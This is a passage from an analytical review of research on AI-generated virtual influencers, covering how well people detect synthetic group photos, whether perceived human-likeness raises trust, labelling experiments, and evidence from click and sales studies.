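*How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs*, a guide by the same team (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024), explains that groups are difficult because each extra person adds two hands, a set of teeth and several limbs that the generator can get wrong, and the shadows all have to be consistent. Faces in a group are also smaller, and the generators of the time drew small faces badly. A portrait with a blurred background avoids most of these problems.

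Contact between people introduces further errors. The guide includes a couple whose fingers merge and a boy who seems to emerge from another boy's legs. It also includes two Japanese businessmen hugging at work, which looks wrong because hugging is uncommon in Japan, especially in professional settings. Cascio Rizzo and colleagues find that a friend makes a persona seem more human than a bystander does, so interactions like these ought to help most. But with a 2024 generator, a friend's arm around the persona's shoulder would also have added places where errors could appear.

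The prompt matters for the same reason. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, a request for a portrait of a blond American faculty member tended to produce convincing images, while a request for a family photo of a Persian woman astronaut with her husband and two toddlers tended to produce images that were easy to identify as synthetic. The second prompt is harder in several ways, so the family may not be the only reason its images were less convincing.

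The results do not fit this explanation perfectly, because candid groups involve the most interaction and so should have been the easiest to detect, but they were harder than posed groups. Viewers may excuse odd limbs in a messy scene because real photographs of such scenes also show people in awkward positions. Participants were slightly worse at recognising candid photographs than posed ones, which is consistent with this. The researchers may also have had to discard more of their candid images to find good ones.

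Viewers also overlook many of the errors. Kamali and colleagues examined the 218 AI images that fewer than 80% of participants had recognized as AI-generated. They found implausible objects or details in 59% of them, such as a tennis racket with slack strings, and anatomical errors in 51%. Only 9% broke the laws of physics, for instance with inconsistent shadows. Yet 61% of participants' comments mentioned anatomy, while 21% mentioned objects or details. Besides hands, which people check, a dinner with friends adds cutlery, chairs and shirt buttons that they mostly overlook.

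All the AI images in this research were fully generated. Some virtual influencers instead appear in ordinary photographs with a living person, whose hands and face are real. The persona can still look wrong, and so can the edges where it meets the rest of the picture. One participant wrote of an image, "Group looks pasted onto background". Nobody appears to have tested whether viewers detect composites of a persona and a real person more or less often than fully generated groups.

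### Newer generators

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) report the most recent test of group scenes in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*. They had 32 analysts employed by the United States government judge 97 pictures from the earlier set, before and after half an hour of training. Before the training, the analysts correctly judged 69% of portraits, 65% of full-body pictures, 74% of posed groups and 76% of candid groups.

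The analysts also found posed groups easier to judge than portraits, by nearly five points. But they found full-body pictures the hardest, while the public found them among the easiest. With so few analysts and about 25 pictures of each type, the order could easily change. The result supports little more than a modest disadvantage for groups compared with portraits.

It is unclear how much training helped analysts judge portraits, and so whether a close-up loses its advantage once viewers know what to look for. The paper reports that training improved accuracy on portraits by 39.8 points, but this cannot be an average gain, because it would raise accuracy from 69% to 109%. The statistic the researchers used mainly compares the difficulty of the two sets of pictures, which they showed in opposite orders to two groups of analysts. Their other coefficients imply that training raised overall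 accuracy by 5 or 6 points, not the 9 they report.

No published study appears to have tested whether people can tell group scenes from 2025 or 2026 generators apart from photographs, so we don't know whether the gap between portraits and groups has closed. Generators have improved at the details that used to show a group scene was synthetic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares images of a person giving a presentation, made from the same prompt by four generators released between March 2022 and November 2025, and the later images are much more realistic. The newest of the four is Google's Nano Banana Pro, which can combine up to 14 reference images and keep up to five people looking consistent, according to *GenShield* (2026). An operator could use it to show a persona with the same friends week after week.

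The gap has probably narrowed, since badly drawn hands, small faces and merged bodies caused much of it and are probably less common now. But portraits have improved too, and the change in the gap depends on which kind of image improved faster. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) provides some evidence on scenes other than portraits. People caught 58% of AI images of everyday life and recognised 80% of photographs, a d′ of about 1.05 with a clear bias towards "real". They caught only 40% of the AI images in a second set of "special" scenarios. These figures are lower than those for any scene type in the 2024 experiment, but the pictures and participants differ too much to attribute the difference to better image generation.

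### Sorting and scrolling

Someone scrolling through Instagram has less time to look at each picture than a participant in a sorting test, and less reason to suspect a fake. Kamali and colleagues randomly varied how long each picture stayed on the screen. After one second, participants correctly identified 72% of AI images. Accuracy rose to 77% after five seconds and 82% after 20. The share of AI images on which people did no better than guessing fell from 43% to 17% over the same range. A longer look helped most with implausible objects and details, so someone scrolling past a generated dinner scene is unlikely to notice errors in the cutlery.

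The screen may also affect accuracy. In the study by Kim and Kim, people on computers were right 3.65 percentage points more often than people on phones, but participants chose their own device, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A group picture probably loses more detail on a phone than a portrait does, because its faces and hands are already smaller.

Lack of suspicion is probably a bigger difference between everyday viewing and the laboratory than lack of time. Ivory and colleagues cite truth-default theory, which holds that people assume information is genuine until something makes them doubt it. Their participants tended to answer "real" even though they knew some faces were artificial. The researchers say this bias may be stronger outside the laboratory, where nobody has given people a reason to doubt.

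Software can help people spot synthetic faces. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol classified 92.8% of portraits correctly, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 correctly identified all 132 AI images it was given, but it also classified 23% of the real photographs as AI-made. A platform that labelled accounts using those classifications would wrongly flag many real people.

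Without a label, most viewers would probably accept either kind of picture as real. If people scrolling through Instagram had a strong bias towards "real" (c = 1.5) and the same sensitivity as in the 2024 experiment, they would identify about 18% of AI portraits and 22% of posed groups as synthetic. Four fewer viewers in every hundred would therefore believe the persona was real if a group replaced a portrait. If belief raised trust by 1.21 points, as calling Isla Robin human did, average trust would fall by only about 0.05 points, far less than adding a companion raised it in the same experiments.

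## Whether perceived realness causes trust

The estimate that a group picture lowers trust in a persona by only 0.05 points depends on the assumption that people trust a persona more when they believe it is a real person. The four-link chain depends on a different one, that a persona gains trust by seeming human even to viewers who know it is artificial. Either assumption could be true without the other. The best test is to change one thing at a time, such as how human the persona looks or what viewers believe about it, and see whether trust changes.

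### The limits of mediation analysis

The first Isla Robin experiment randomised who saw the companion, so the difference in trust between the two groups is good evidence that the companion raised trust. But perceived human-likeness was measured rather than randomised, so a halo effect could have raised both human-likeness ratings and trust. In the mediation analysis, the resulting correlation would appear as an effect of human-likeness on trust.

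An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Ten people see a persona alone and ten others see it with a friend. Everyone who likes the picture rates the persona 4 for both human-likeness and trust, and everyone else rates it 2 for both. Human-likeness has no effect on trust. The friend only makes the picture more likeable, so six people like it instead of three.

| | Persona alone | Persona with friend |
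|---|---|---|
| People who like the picture (both ratings 4) | 3 | 6 |
| People who do not (both ratings 2) | 7 | 4 |
| Average human-likeness | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Average trust | 2.6 | 3.2 |

Adding a friend to the picture raises the persona's human-likeness rating by 0.6 points. Among people who saw the same picture, each extra point of human-likeness goes with one extra point of trust. The product, 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, equals the whole gain in trust. A researcher using mediation analysis would conclude that the friend increased trust entirely by making the persona seem human, even though human-likeness had no effect on trust.

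More generally, suppose that liking adds *a* points to human-likeness and *c* points to trust, and that each point of human-likeness really adds *b* points of trust. Among people who saw the same picture, the analysis will find a slope of

b + a × c × (variance of liking ÷ variance of human-likeness).

Only *b* is the effect the theory is about. In the example, *b* is 0 and *a* and *c* are both 2. If liking is coded as 0 or 1, the variance of human-likeness is four times that of liking, so the slope is 0 + 2 × 2 × ¼ = 1.

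In the Isla Robin data, trust ratings were on average 0.40 points higher for each additional point of human-likeness. Given the spread of the two ratings, that is a correlation of about .48. Liking alone would produce a correlation of that size if it correlated at about .7 with each rating, since .7 × .7 = .49.

A correlation that high is plausible when people judge a stranger from a picture. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures*, Long, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had 817 Americans rate the people in profile pictures on eight adjectives, such as "likable", "competent" and "honest". When the researchers modelled attractiveness, competence and integrity as separate impressions, the correlations between them ranged from .94 to .97. Participants seem to have formed one good or bad impression and expressed it in different words. Human-likeness was not among the adjectives, so it may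 be more distinct from these three impressions than they are from one another.

Adjusting for liking helps only as far as the measure of liking is accurate. A short likeability scale captures only part of a general impression, and the rest still connects human-likeness to trust. Changing human-likeness directly while keeping everything else the same is more reliable.

### Making a persona look more human

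Qu's first experiment included such a comparison, between the human-like virtual influencer and an anime version that the researchers made from the same picture. Participants knew that both were virtual. The human-like version scored higher for humanness (2.41 against 1.74 out of 7) but no higher for trust.

This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the experiment was too small to rule out the expected gain in trust. If each point of human-likeness added 0.40 points of trust, as the Isla Robin analysis implies, the human-like version should have gained about 0.27 points. That is within the 95% confidence interval for the difference in trust, which runs from a loss of about 0.6 points to a gain of about 0.35 (calculated from the printed averages, assuming groups of equal size).

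A larger problem is that changing a figure's looks may not change the kind of human-likeness that matters. Olbermann and Nagl's *Reputation through artificial intelligence* (2025) tested virtual influencers as company spokespeople. The 169 participants read an invented news article about a fitness-watch company suspected of collecting customers' data without permission, then an Instagram apology from the company's brand ambassador. The ambassador was a human woman, a realistic virtual woman or an animated one, always in the same pose and clothes.

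| Rating (1 to 7) | Human | Realistic virtual | Animated virtual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual human-likeness | 4.61 | 2.95 | 2.45 |
| Mental human-likeness | 3.84 | 2.85 | 2.83 |

The realistic virtual woman looked more human than the animated one but did not seem to have any more of a mind. Of the two ratings, mental human-likeness was also the better predictor of how similar participants felt to the ambassador. In the researchers' model, similarity leads people to want to be like the ambassador, and this makes them more willing to accept the apology as sincere. Multiplying their estimates for each step gives the benefit of the more realistic drawing:

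0.49 × 0.11 × 0.53 × 0.57 ≈ 0.016 points on a seven-point scale.

Even that tiny figure assumes that every step is causal, and Olbermann and Nagl point out that they have shown only correlations.

The mental rating is also the one a companion should affect most. In the closest randomised test, a chatbot experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, a more human conversational style did not increase trust overall. The experiment tested chatbots rather than influencers, but it was far larger than any of the persona experiments.

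More realism can be a disadvantage. Dominyka Venciute and colleagues (2026) compared AI-generated influencers with people from stock photographs, according to MediaCat's *Influencer study*. Cartoon-like influencers made people more likely to say they would engage or buy than realistic virtual ones did, and performed about as well as the humans. Their advantage was clearest for digital products. Attitudes towards the brand were similar for all three types. The researchers conclude that consumers prefer an influencer who is either clearly human or clearly artificial. However, engagement and purchases come at the end of the four-link chain, and a cartoon-like influencer could increase both by being amusing, without being more trusted.

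Jang, Jin and Bright's *Sponsored by a robot* suggests why such results vary. In their experiment with 293 people, virtual influencers that seemed more human also seemed more eerie, more attractive and more authentic. Attractiveness and authenticity were associated with better attitudes towards the influencer and stronger intentions to buy. Making a persona look more human may therefore change several impressions at once, some helpful and some harmful, and the overall result will depend on the particular face.

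Leaving out the face altogether may also make little difference when there is enough text. In *Picturing the fictitious person*, Salminen, Santos and colleagues (2024) studied design personas, which are descriptions of fictional users that help a team plan a product. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, and 216 participants saw them either with no picture or with one from DALL-E or Midjourney. The pictures did not significantly change how participants perceived the personas, which the researchers attribute to the strength of the written story. An Instagram caption tells much less of a story, so a picture probably matters more there.

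### Why people trust some synthetic faces more

Studies disagree about whether people trust artificial faces less than real ones. Benjamin Balas and Jonathan Pacella reported in 2017 that people found computer-generated faces less trustworthy than real ones. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid found the opposite with faces from a GAN. They asked 223 people to rate 128 faces from 1 (very untrustworthy) to 7 (very trustworthy), according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. The World Economic Forum's *People trust AI fake faces more than real ones* (2022) reports that the synthetic faces scored 7.7% higher on average. That is about a third of a point.

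In the same year, Tucciarelli, Vehar and colleagues (2022), in *On the realness of people who do not exist*, found that people judged GAN faces real more often than they did photographs of actual people. Together, the two results seem to suggest that synthetic faces win trust because they look more real.

A later experiment makes that explanation unlikely. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes a test with 96 faces, some from a newer diffusion model. Participants found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces. Yet when a new group rated trustworthiness, the diffusion faces scored highest, at 4.70, followed by GAN faces at 4.36 and real faces at 4.03. If looking real caused trust, the GAN faces should have scored higher than the diffusion faces.

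Average looks are a better explanation. Image generators learn from very many photographs and tend to produce regular faces with few unusual features, and people generally find such faces attractive and familiar. The qualities that Gray and colleagues cite as a reason for AI hyperrealism could therefore also raise trust directly. In that case, seeming real and being trusted would be correlated without one causing the other. In an experiment reported in University of Milano-Bicocca's *Artificial faces*, participants who did not know that any of the faces were artificial found the AI-generated ones more familiar and more pleasing than the photographs.

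Long and colleagues' experiment also fits this explanation. They used the app Remini to generate portraits of 12 people from several photographs of each, then compared these with professional photographs of them. Each portrait kept the person's own features, so there was less opportunity for averaging. Participants rated the AI portraits as better pictures, but trusted the people in them only 0.12 points more on a nine-point scale, a gap small enough to be due to chance. An operator who generates a new face may therefore gain some trust from its regular features, whether or not followers think it belongs to a real person.

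Computer-graphics faces have no such built-in advantage. For *Avatars versus the people*, Nasser Oesterreich, Fysh and Bindemann (2025) scanned 40 people in three dimensions and rendered their heads as digital avatars. When 30 participants saw only avatars and another 30 saw only photographs, average trust did not differ significantly (4.04 for avatars, 4.36 for photographs). In another experiment, 30 people saw a mix of both, and trust averaged 3.07 for avatars and 4.42 for photographs.

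The avatars were the same in both experiments, so their looks alone cannot explain why the gap grew from about 0.3 points to more than 1.3. The people who saw both kinds of image could compare them, and they knew that some were artificial because they had just sorted them into photographs and avatars. Either the comparison or the knowledge could have lowered trust. If comparison was the main reason, showing a rendered persona beside a real person is risky, as consistency theory and the uncanny valley predict. If knowledge was the main reason, a companion should do less harm on an account whose followers already know that the persona is virtual.

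### Changing what viewers believe

An experiment that changes only a figure's label can separate the effect of what participants believe about the figure from the effect of how it looks, because every participant sees the same figure. The second Isla Robin experiment used this design. Qu's three experiments also presented one figure as either a human or a virtual influencer, but their results were less consistent.

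| Experiment | Change in rated humanness when called human | Change in trust when called human |
|---|---|---|
| Isla Robin alone | Not reported | +1.21 |
| Isla Robin with a companion | Not reported | +0.39 |
| Qu, plain background | +0.96 | +0.59 |
| Qu, meadow | +1.51 | +0.07 |
| Qu, with a companion | +1.04 | +0.41 |

The meadow experiment produced the largest change in humanness and, averaged across two backgrounds, almost no change in trust. Calling the influencer human raised trust by 0.29 points when the meadow was photographed but lowered it by 0.16 when the meadow was obviously virtual. Viewers may doubt that someone is human when the scenery looks like a video game, and may then wonder why the account presents the influencer as human.

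Such doubts probably weaken most label experiments. Participants in Qu's experiments who read that the influencer was human still rated the influencer's humanness at only 3.4 to 3.6 out of 7 on average. The second and third experiments used Daisy, an existing virtual influencer, so some participants may have disbelieved the label because they could see she was a rendering. Actually believing that a persona is real could therefore have a larger effect than the table suggests.

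A false label may also explain why two virtual influencers seemed less authentic when they were presented as human, a result that surprised the researchers. *Virtual Influencers vs. Human Influencers in the Context of Influencer Marketing* (2024) used the same Instagram pictures of the influencers, Lucy and Rozy, for both groups. Its 130 participants rated how genuine, real and authentic the pair seemed. The average was 4.19 out of 7 when the profiles said they were virtual and 3.59 when the profiles said they were human. People who believed more strongly in the abilities of machines found the virtual versions especially authentic.

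The researchers suggest that the novelty of virtual influencers helped, and that the advertised product, a smartphone, suited them. Honesty may also have helped, since a character who admits to being virtual is telling the truth, while a rendered face with a human biography may seem slightly off. The researchers also removed ten people from the "human" group for recognising Lucy and Rozy, but had no reason to remove similar people from the other group, which left the groups less comparable than random assignment had made them. Participants who found the influencers more authentic also trusted them more, but that is another correlation between two ratings, and general liking could produce it too.

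Long and colleagues' experiment suggests that trust depends less on whether people believe a portrait is AI-made than on whether they believe the person is real. Each participant saw three portraits with a caption crediting either a photography firm or an AI tool that had worked from real photographs of the person. The researchers assigned the captions regardless of how the pictures had been made, so many were false. The AI caption lowered ratings of the picture's quality by 0.15 points out of 7, but it lowered trust in the person by only 0.05 points out of 9, which was not significant. The confidence interval excludes an average loss of more than about 0.27 points, or 0.15 standard deviations. By comparison, calling Isla Robin virtual lowered trust by roughly 0.9 standard deviations.

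Both labels said that something was artificial, but Isla Robin's said that the person did not exist, whereas the AI caption in Long and colleagues' experiment described an artificial picture of a real person. People may not much mind an artificial image if it shows a real person who can have opinions and be held accountable for them. But among other differences between the experiments, the people in the portraits were not recommending anything, so participants had less reason to care about honesty. A fairer comparison would use the same endorsement with three different labels: a photograph of a real person, an AI image of a real person, and an AI image of nobody.

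Although the average effect in that experiment was small, the caption's effect varied with how much participants said they knew about AI, which Long and colleagues asked them afterwards. Their coefficients imply that among people one standard deviation above average in self-rated knowledge, the AI caption raised trust by about 0.5 points when the picture really was AI-generated and lowered it by about as much when it was a photograph. The researchers suggest that such people are comfortable with AI and warm to others who use it, but this does not explain why the caption lowered their trust when the picture was a photograph. Perhaps they could tell when a caption was wrong and found the mismatch suspicious. This analysis was exploratory, and seeing the pictures may have influenced how much people thought they knew.

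Eiserbeck, Maier and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake smiles matter less*, showed 30 participants photographs of real faces and told them that some were fake. Smiles seemed less positive when participants thought the face was fake. If a companion helps partly because the persona looks happier beside a friend, clearly labelling the persona as synthetic may reduce that benefit.

Tucciarelli and colleagues studied something closer to trusting behaviour. In their second study, people were more likely to go along with information from faces they had earlier judged to be real, even if the faces were synthetic. Participants judged realness themselves, so a friendly face could have seemed both more real and more worth listening to. Their third study avoided this problem by telling only half the participants that some faces might be synthetic. The informed half trusted all the faces less, including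 the real ones, according to *People's trust of 'fake faces' could make them more susceptible* (2022), a summary from Royal Holloway, University of London.

Suspicion therefore lowers trust, but a general warning does not make people more selective. As more people learn about synthetic faces, human influencers may lose trust as well, which would narrow their advantage over virtual ones without helping anybody. A label on a particular account is more precise, though adding detail to it seems to matter little. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, showed 105 participants AI images with labels ranging from "AI-generated" to an explanation with a disclaimer. The longer labels were clearer, but they did not change how believable the images seemed or how likely people were to like them. Every AI image had a label, so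 the experiment does not show how having a label compares with having none.

### A human streamer and a virtual one

Some studies compare existing human and virtual influencers, who differ in much more than how real they seem. Stein, Breves and Anders (2022), in *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers*, tried to keep the other differences small. They used videos of the virtual streamer CodeMiko and the human streamer MeghanYeah playing the same part of a horror game in similar witch costumes. They measured parasocial interaction, a viewer's one-sided involvement with a media figure, with questions about attention, liking and the urge to reply. Parasocial interaction may make trust easier to win, but it is not the same as trust.

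CodeMiko scored 3.09 out of 5 for parasocial interaction and MeghanYeah 3.00, which was not a significant difference. Stein and colleagues used a mediation analysis to explain why seeming more human had not helped MeghanYeah. They estimated that she gained 0.10 points by seeming to have a more human mind and 0.09 by seeming more similar to the viewer. After also accounting for small effects through looks and wishful identification, the remaining difference favoured CodeMiko by 0.26 points, so the advantages and disadvantages roughly cancelled out.

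The researchers think the novelty of a virtual streamer may explain CodeMiko's hidden advantage, but it could also be a product of the analysis. Suppose one viewer of each video rates the human-likeness of the streamer's mind 4 out of 5. That is an ordinary score for MeghanYeah but a high one for CodeMiko, so the CodeMiko viewer is probably the more generous rater. Generous raters will also tend to report more involvement, particularly on a scale that includes how much they liked the streamer. Because the analysis compares viewers with equal human-likeness scores, this difference between raters would appear as an advantage for CodeMiko.

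There was only one streamer of each kind, so something either of them said could also have affected the result. The videos also differed in how much of the audience's chat they showed. The safest conclusion is that viewers watching three minutes of a horror game can be as involved with a figure who seems less human as with one who seems more human.

### The missing effect for "human" Isla Robin

Cascio Rizzo and colleagues have a good reply to the suggestion that general liking explains their companion effect. The same pleasant picture did not increase trust in Isla Robin when she was presented as human.

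However, participants already trusted the "human" version much more. The scale allowed much higher ratings, but participants may have been unwilling to give them, since few people would rate a stranger recommending a bar 5 or 6 for honesty. The experiment was also too small to rule out a benefit of up to about 0.4 points.

Liking may also matter more when people have less else to go on, which is why Qu expects surroundings to affect virtual influencers more than human ones. Someone who knows that a human influencer has been to the bar can consider whether she is a good judge of bars. A virtual influencer has not been there, so viewers may rely on the mood of the picture instead. A pleasant scene with a friend would then raise trust in the virtual influencer but not in the human one, even if the virtual influencer seemed no more human.

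Researchers could test this with a human influencer whom people distrust for another reason. Participants might read that she has often praised products without disclosing that companies paid her, which should lower trust to about the level of the virtual Isla Robin without making anyone doubt that she is human. If a companion also raised trust in her by 0.8 points, the benefit would come from repairing low trust, whatever its cause. If the companion made no difference, the case that human-likeness explains the benefit would be much stronger.

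### Which kind of realness matters more

The evidence that believing a figure is human affects trust is better than the evidence that human-likeness does. Researchers have randomly varied what people believed about an identical figure, and in most comparisons people trusted her more when they thought she was human. The effect ranges from almost nothing to more than a point, and it seems to depend on whether the picture makes the label credible. It also appears to come more from believing that the person exists than from believing that the picture is a photograph.

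Attempts to increase trust by making a figure more human-like without changing that belief have been less successful. Qu's human-like version earned no more trust than the cartoon, and the more human chatbot received no more money. The strongest evidence that human-likeness increases trust is still the correlation in the first Isla Robin experiment, which general liking could explain. But no experiment has yet made an influencer's mind seem more human, kept everything else the same and measured trust, so human-likeness could still have an effect.

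However, believing that Isla Robin was real cannot easily explain why companions increased trust, because the participants who saw the virtual version all knew she was virtual. Unless the friend made some of them forget or doubt this, the extra trust had another cause, such as human-likeness, a more likeable picture or the presence of a real customer in the bar.

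## Evidence from advertising and sales

A company that pays for a post wants people to buy something, whatever raised their trust in Isla Robin. Participants said they were more willing to choose the bar when she appeared with a companion, but people often don't do what they say they will. Clicks on real advertisements are closer to a purchase, and sales records are closer still. There is less evidence about clicks than about stated intentions, and even less about sales. Little of this evidence involves companions.

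### What people say they would buy

*Effects of Product Type on Persuasion Mechanisms of Human and Virtual Influencers* (Rejón-Guardia, Palomas-Gómez and Molinillo, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,681 social media users, whom interviewers approached in public places in Spanish cities. Each participant saw Instagram material promoting either a nutritional supplement, bought for practical reasons, or a cosmetic cream, bought more for pleasure. The endorser was virtual (Lil Miquela or Bermuda) or human (Rosalía or the singer Aitana, not the synthetic Aitana López).

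Participants identified more with the human influencers than with the virtual ones and felt closer to them. The gap in closeness was larger for the cream than for the supplement. The researchers write that virtual influencers excel at promoting practical products, but their results show only that virtual influencers trailed by less for the supplement. They also say virtual influencers seem more objective, but they did not measure this.

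The paper does not give the average purchase intention for each group, but its correlations allow an estimate. One table appears to have the labels for influencer type and product type swapped, because its values fit the rest of the analysis only if the labels are switched. With that correction, having a human endorser correlated at .18 with purchase intention, which implies a rating roughly half a point higher on a seven-point scale. It correlated at .38 with felt closeness but only .13 with brand credibility. A human endorser therefore seems to have made people feel much closer to the endorser without making the brand much more believable.

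Fame may explain some of this. Rosalía had 27.6 million followers and Bermuda had 224,000, so participants may have felt closer to a singer they already liked.

The persona's message matters too. In *Making Sense?*, Zhou, Yan and Jiang (2023) showed 982 people a tweet recommending a hotel, from an influencer described as either virtual or human. The tweet praised how everything at the hotel looked, sounded, felt, smelled or tasted.

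| What the tweet praised | Intention to book, virtual influencer (1 to 7) | Intention to book, human influencer (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Looks | 3.44 | 3.51 |
| Sound | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Touch | 3.06 | 3.75 |
| Smell | 2.86 | 3.64 |
| Taste | 3.15 | 3.68 |

The virtual influencer did about as well as the human one when the tweet was about looks or sound, and clearly worse otherwise. People may accept that a digital character can "see", as a robot vacuum cleaner does, but they find it hard to imagine one tasting food.

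General distrust cannot easily explain this pattern. In a pretest with 195 people, the two influencers did not differ significantly in trustworthiness. A pretest of that size could miss a small difference, but not one as large as the virtual label produced for Isla Robin. In another of the experiments, which advertised a T-shirt, the virtual influencer did worse only when the post described how the shirt felt. When the post mentioned no senses, intention to buy did not differ significantly between the virtual influencer (2.31) and the human one (2.09).

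So a persona can lose a sale by claiming an experience it cannot have, even if people's general trust in it does not fall. A human companion might solve that problem without making the persona seem more human. For example, Lil Miquela cannot taste the soup, but the caption could quote a friend who did. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it fits the suggestion that Isla Robin's companion helped by being a real customer.

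Ozdemir (2024), in the thesis *Virtual Entities as Brand Endorsers*, provides better evidence that human-likeness itself can matter. In one experiment, 292 people read that a clothing brand was working with a virtual influencer and saw either a realistic figure or a less realistic one. Other people had rated the two figures as similarly likeable, attractive and creepy. The realistic figure scored 0.39 points higher for trust (3.73 against 3.34 out of 7), and ratings of the brand were 0.83 points higher. The gain in trust is clearer than the one Qu found, and Ozdemir's participants knew that the figure they saw was virtual. But trust may not be the main reason for the better brand ratings, since the estimated effect through trust could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.48 points.

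The benefit of realism also depended on wording. In a second experiment, with 411 people, the influencer's post either used words such as "I" and "my" or avoided them.

| Trust rating (1 to 7) | Realistic figure | Less realistic figure |
|---|---|---|
| Post uses "I" and "my" | 4.17 | 3.04 |
| Post avoids them | 3.48 | 3.54 |

Talking in the first person helped the figure that looked human and seems to have hurt the one that didn't. If companions worked the same way, they should help realistic personas most, but the latest work by Cascio Rizzo and colleagues finds the opposite. Showing a persona with a friend may therefore affect viewers differently from having it talk in the first person.

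Another set of Ozdemir's experiments compared virtual and human influencers. The virtual ones seemed less credible, and people had a lower opinion of the brands they endorsed. The difference disappeared when the endorsement used rational rather than emotional language. A persona can list a phone's features as well as anyone, but people may wonder how it could adore the phone. These experiments measured attitudes towards brands, though, and people like many brands they never buy.

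### What people click on

Zhou and colleagues also tested their idea on a shopping website, with advertisements for headphones to wear in bed. The site showed each of 6,522 viewers one of four versions at random. When the advertisement described how the headphones felt, 2.0% of viewers clicked if the endorser was human and 0.7% if it was virtual. When it described the sound, 1.1% clicked with the human endorser and 1.6% with the virtual one, and the difference was not significant.

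This test is valuable because the viewers were shoppers who didn't know they were in an experiment. But it produced only 89 clicks in total. For the advertisements about touch, the odds of a click could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to nearly six times as high with the human endorser.

*AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study of whether it matters that an advertisement looks AI-made. It uses data from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news websites. In July 2023 Taboola gave advertisers a free tool that made images with Stable Diffusion 2. Advertisers often run several versions of an advertisement at once, so the researchers compared AI-generated and human-made images within sets of "sibling" advertisements, which had the same advertiser, campaign, product and start date. They found 4,633 sibling advertisements from 202 advertisers,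 and people saw these advertisements about 370 million times.

On average, the siblings with AI images did as well as the others. A difference appeared when the researchers asked five people to judge whether each image was AI-generated or human-made. The table shows the percentage of views that led to a click.

| Image | Looked human-made, or raters were unsure | Looked AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 0.79% | 0.62% |
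| Human-made | 0.67% | 0.55% |

These are raw averages, but a comparison of siblings gives a similar result. An AI image that looked definitely human-made got about 33% more clicks than a human-made image with the same rating. The advantage disappeared slightly past the middle of the scale, about where raters went from being unsure to suspecting AI.

However, nobody randomised how artificial the images looked. Strong colours made images look AI-made, but they may also put people off for other reasons. The researchers adjusted for colour and many other visual features, but these cannot capture everything that makes a picture unappealing. Human-made images that looked AI-made also had a lower click rate than other human-made images, as we would expect if poor design caused some of the effect.

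The advertisements were also very different from Lil Miquela. Slides that Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues presented on the research in 2026 include an advertisement headlined "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!" An image that looks like a photograph may make such an offer seem genuine, but believing an offer is different from trusting a character. The slides also show that images from newer generators still vary in how AI-made they look.

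Among campaigns that aimed to sell something, the share of clicks that led to a purchase or other intended action did not differ significantly between AI-generated and human-made images, or with how artificial the images looked. For AI images in general, the data are consistent with anything from about 5% fewer such actions per click to 46% more than for human-made images.

Telling people that an advertisement is AI-made may matter more than letting them guess. NYU Stern summarises a study in which disclosure cut clicks by 31.5%. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* (2025) reports that the advertisements were tested on Google's display network. Without disclosure, advertisements that AI had created from scratch got more clicks than those by human experts. By contrast, an AI caption had only a tiny effect on trust in the people in profile pictures.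 Perhaps the label makes the offer look shoddy or suspicious, whatever viewers think of anyone in the picture.

### What people buy

The best sales evidence comes from livestream shopping in China, where presenters demonstrate products that viewers can order during the broadcast. In *AI-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied digital presenters on Tmall, a large shopping site. UBC News' *AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet* (2025) describes the results. A fashion retailer used digital presenters for 72 products, human presenters for 74 and no presenter for 182. Human presenters raised sales significantly, while digital ones barely did better than no presenter. The retailer chose which products got which presenter, so the products may have differed in ways that affected sales.

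The researchers then ran a randomised experiment with an online grocer, starting with a simple cartoon presenter and adding human-like features. A more human look and voice brought modest gains. Letting the presenter answer viewers' questions in real time increased the number of products sold by 25% and revenue by 86%. It was the only change that brought sales up to the level of human presenters.

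This could be because answering questions makes the presenter seem human, or because the answers are useful. A shopper who asks whether a sauce contains nuts may buy it because of the answer, without feeling any warmer towards the presenter. Adding a prize draw raised revenue by 70%, though it does not obviously make a cartoon seem more like a person. The modest gains from looks and voices are therefore the better guide to the effect of human-likeness alone.

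No study appears to have tested whether companions increase sales, perhaps partly because the experiment would need to be so large. On matched Instagram posts, a companion was associated with 13% higher engagement. If a companion raised purchases by the same proportion, and one viewer in a thousand normally buys the product, a test would need about a million viewers for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large retailer such as Magalu could run this test, but a university laboratory could not do so alone.

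### Where the 58% figure comes from

Marketing articles often fill this gap with surveys. In its interview with Jonah Berger, Knowledge at Wharton repeated that 58% of American consumers follow at least one virtual influencer and that 40% have bought something one promoted. The 58% comes from *Virtual Influencers Survey + INFOGRAPHIC* (2022), for which The Influencer Marketing Factory, an influencer marketing agency, asked 1,044 American adults online in March 2022 whether they followed any virtual influencers.

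Taken literally, the figure would mean about 150 million American adults, but Lil Miquela had only about 3 million followers worldwide. When the agency announced the results, it counted 35 verified virtual influencers on Instagram. Even if no American followed more than one of them, the 35 accounts would have needed an average of over 4 million American followers each. Other platforms and unverified accounts would add some, but many respondents were probably thinking of cartoon characters and brand mascots, or answering carelessly.

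The sample was also younger than the country. According to ION, 75% of respondents aged 18 to 24 followed a virtual influencer, compared with 26% of those aged 55 and over. Weighting the age groups by their approximate shares of the adult population lowers the overall figure to about 50%, but doesn't correct for the kind of person who answers online surveys about influencers. The original figure still spread under headlines such as Retail TouchPoints' *58% of Americans Follow at Least One Virtual Influencer*.

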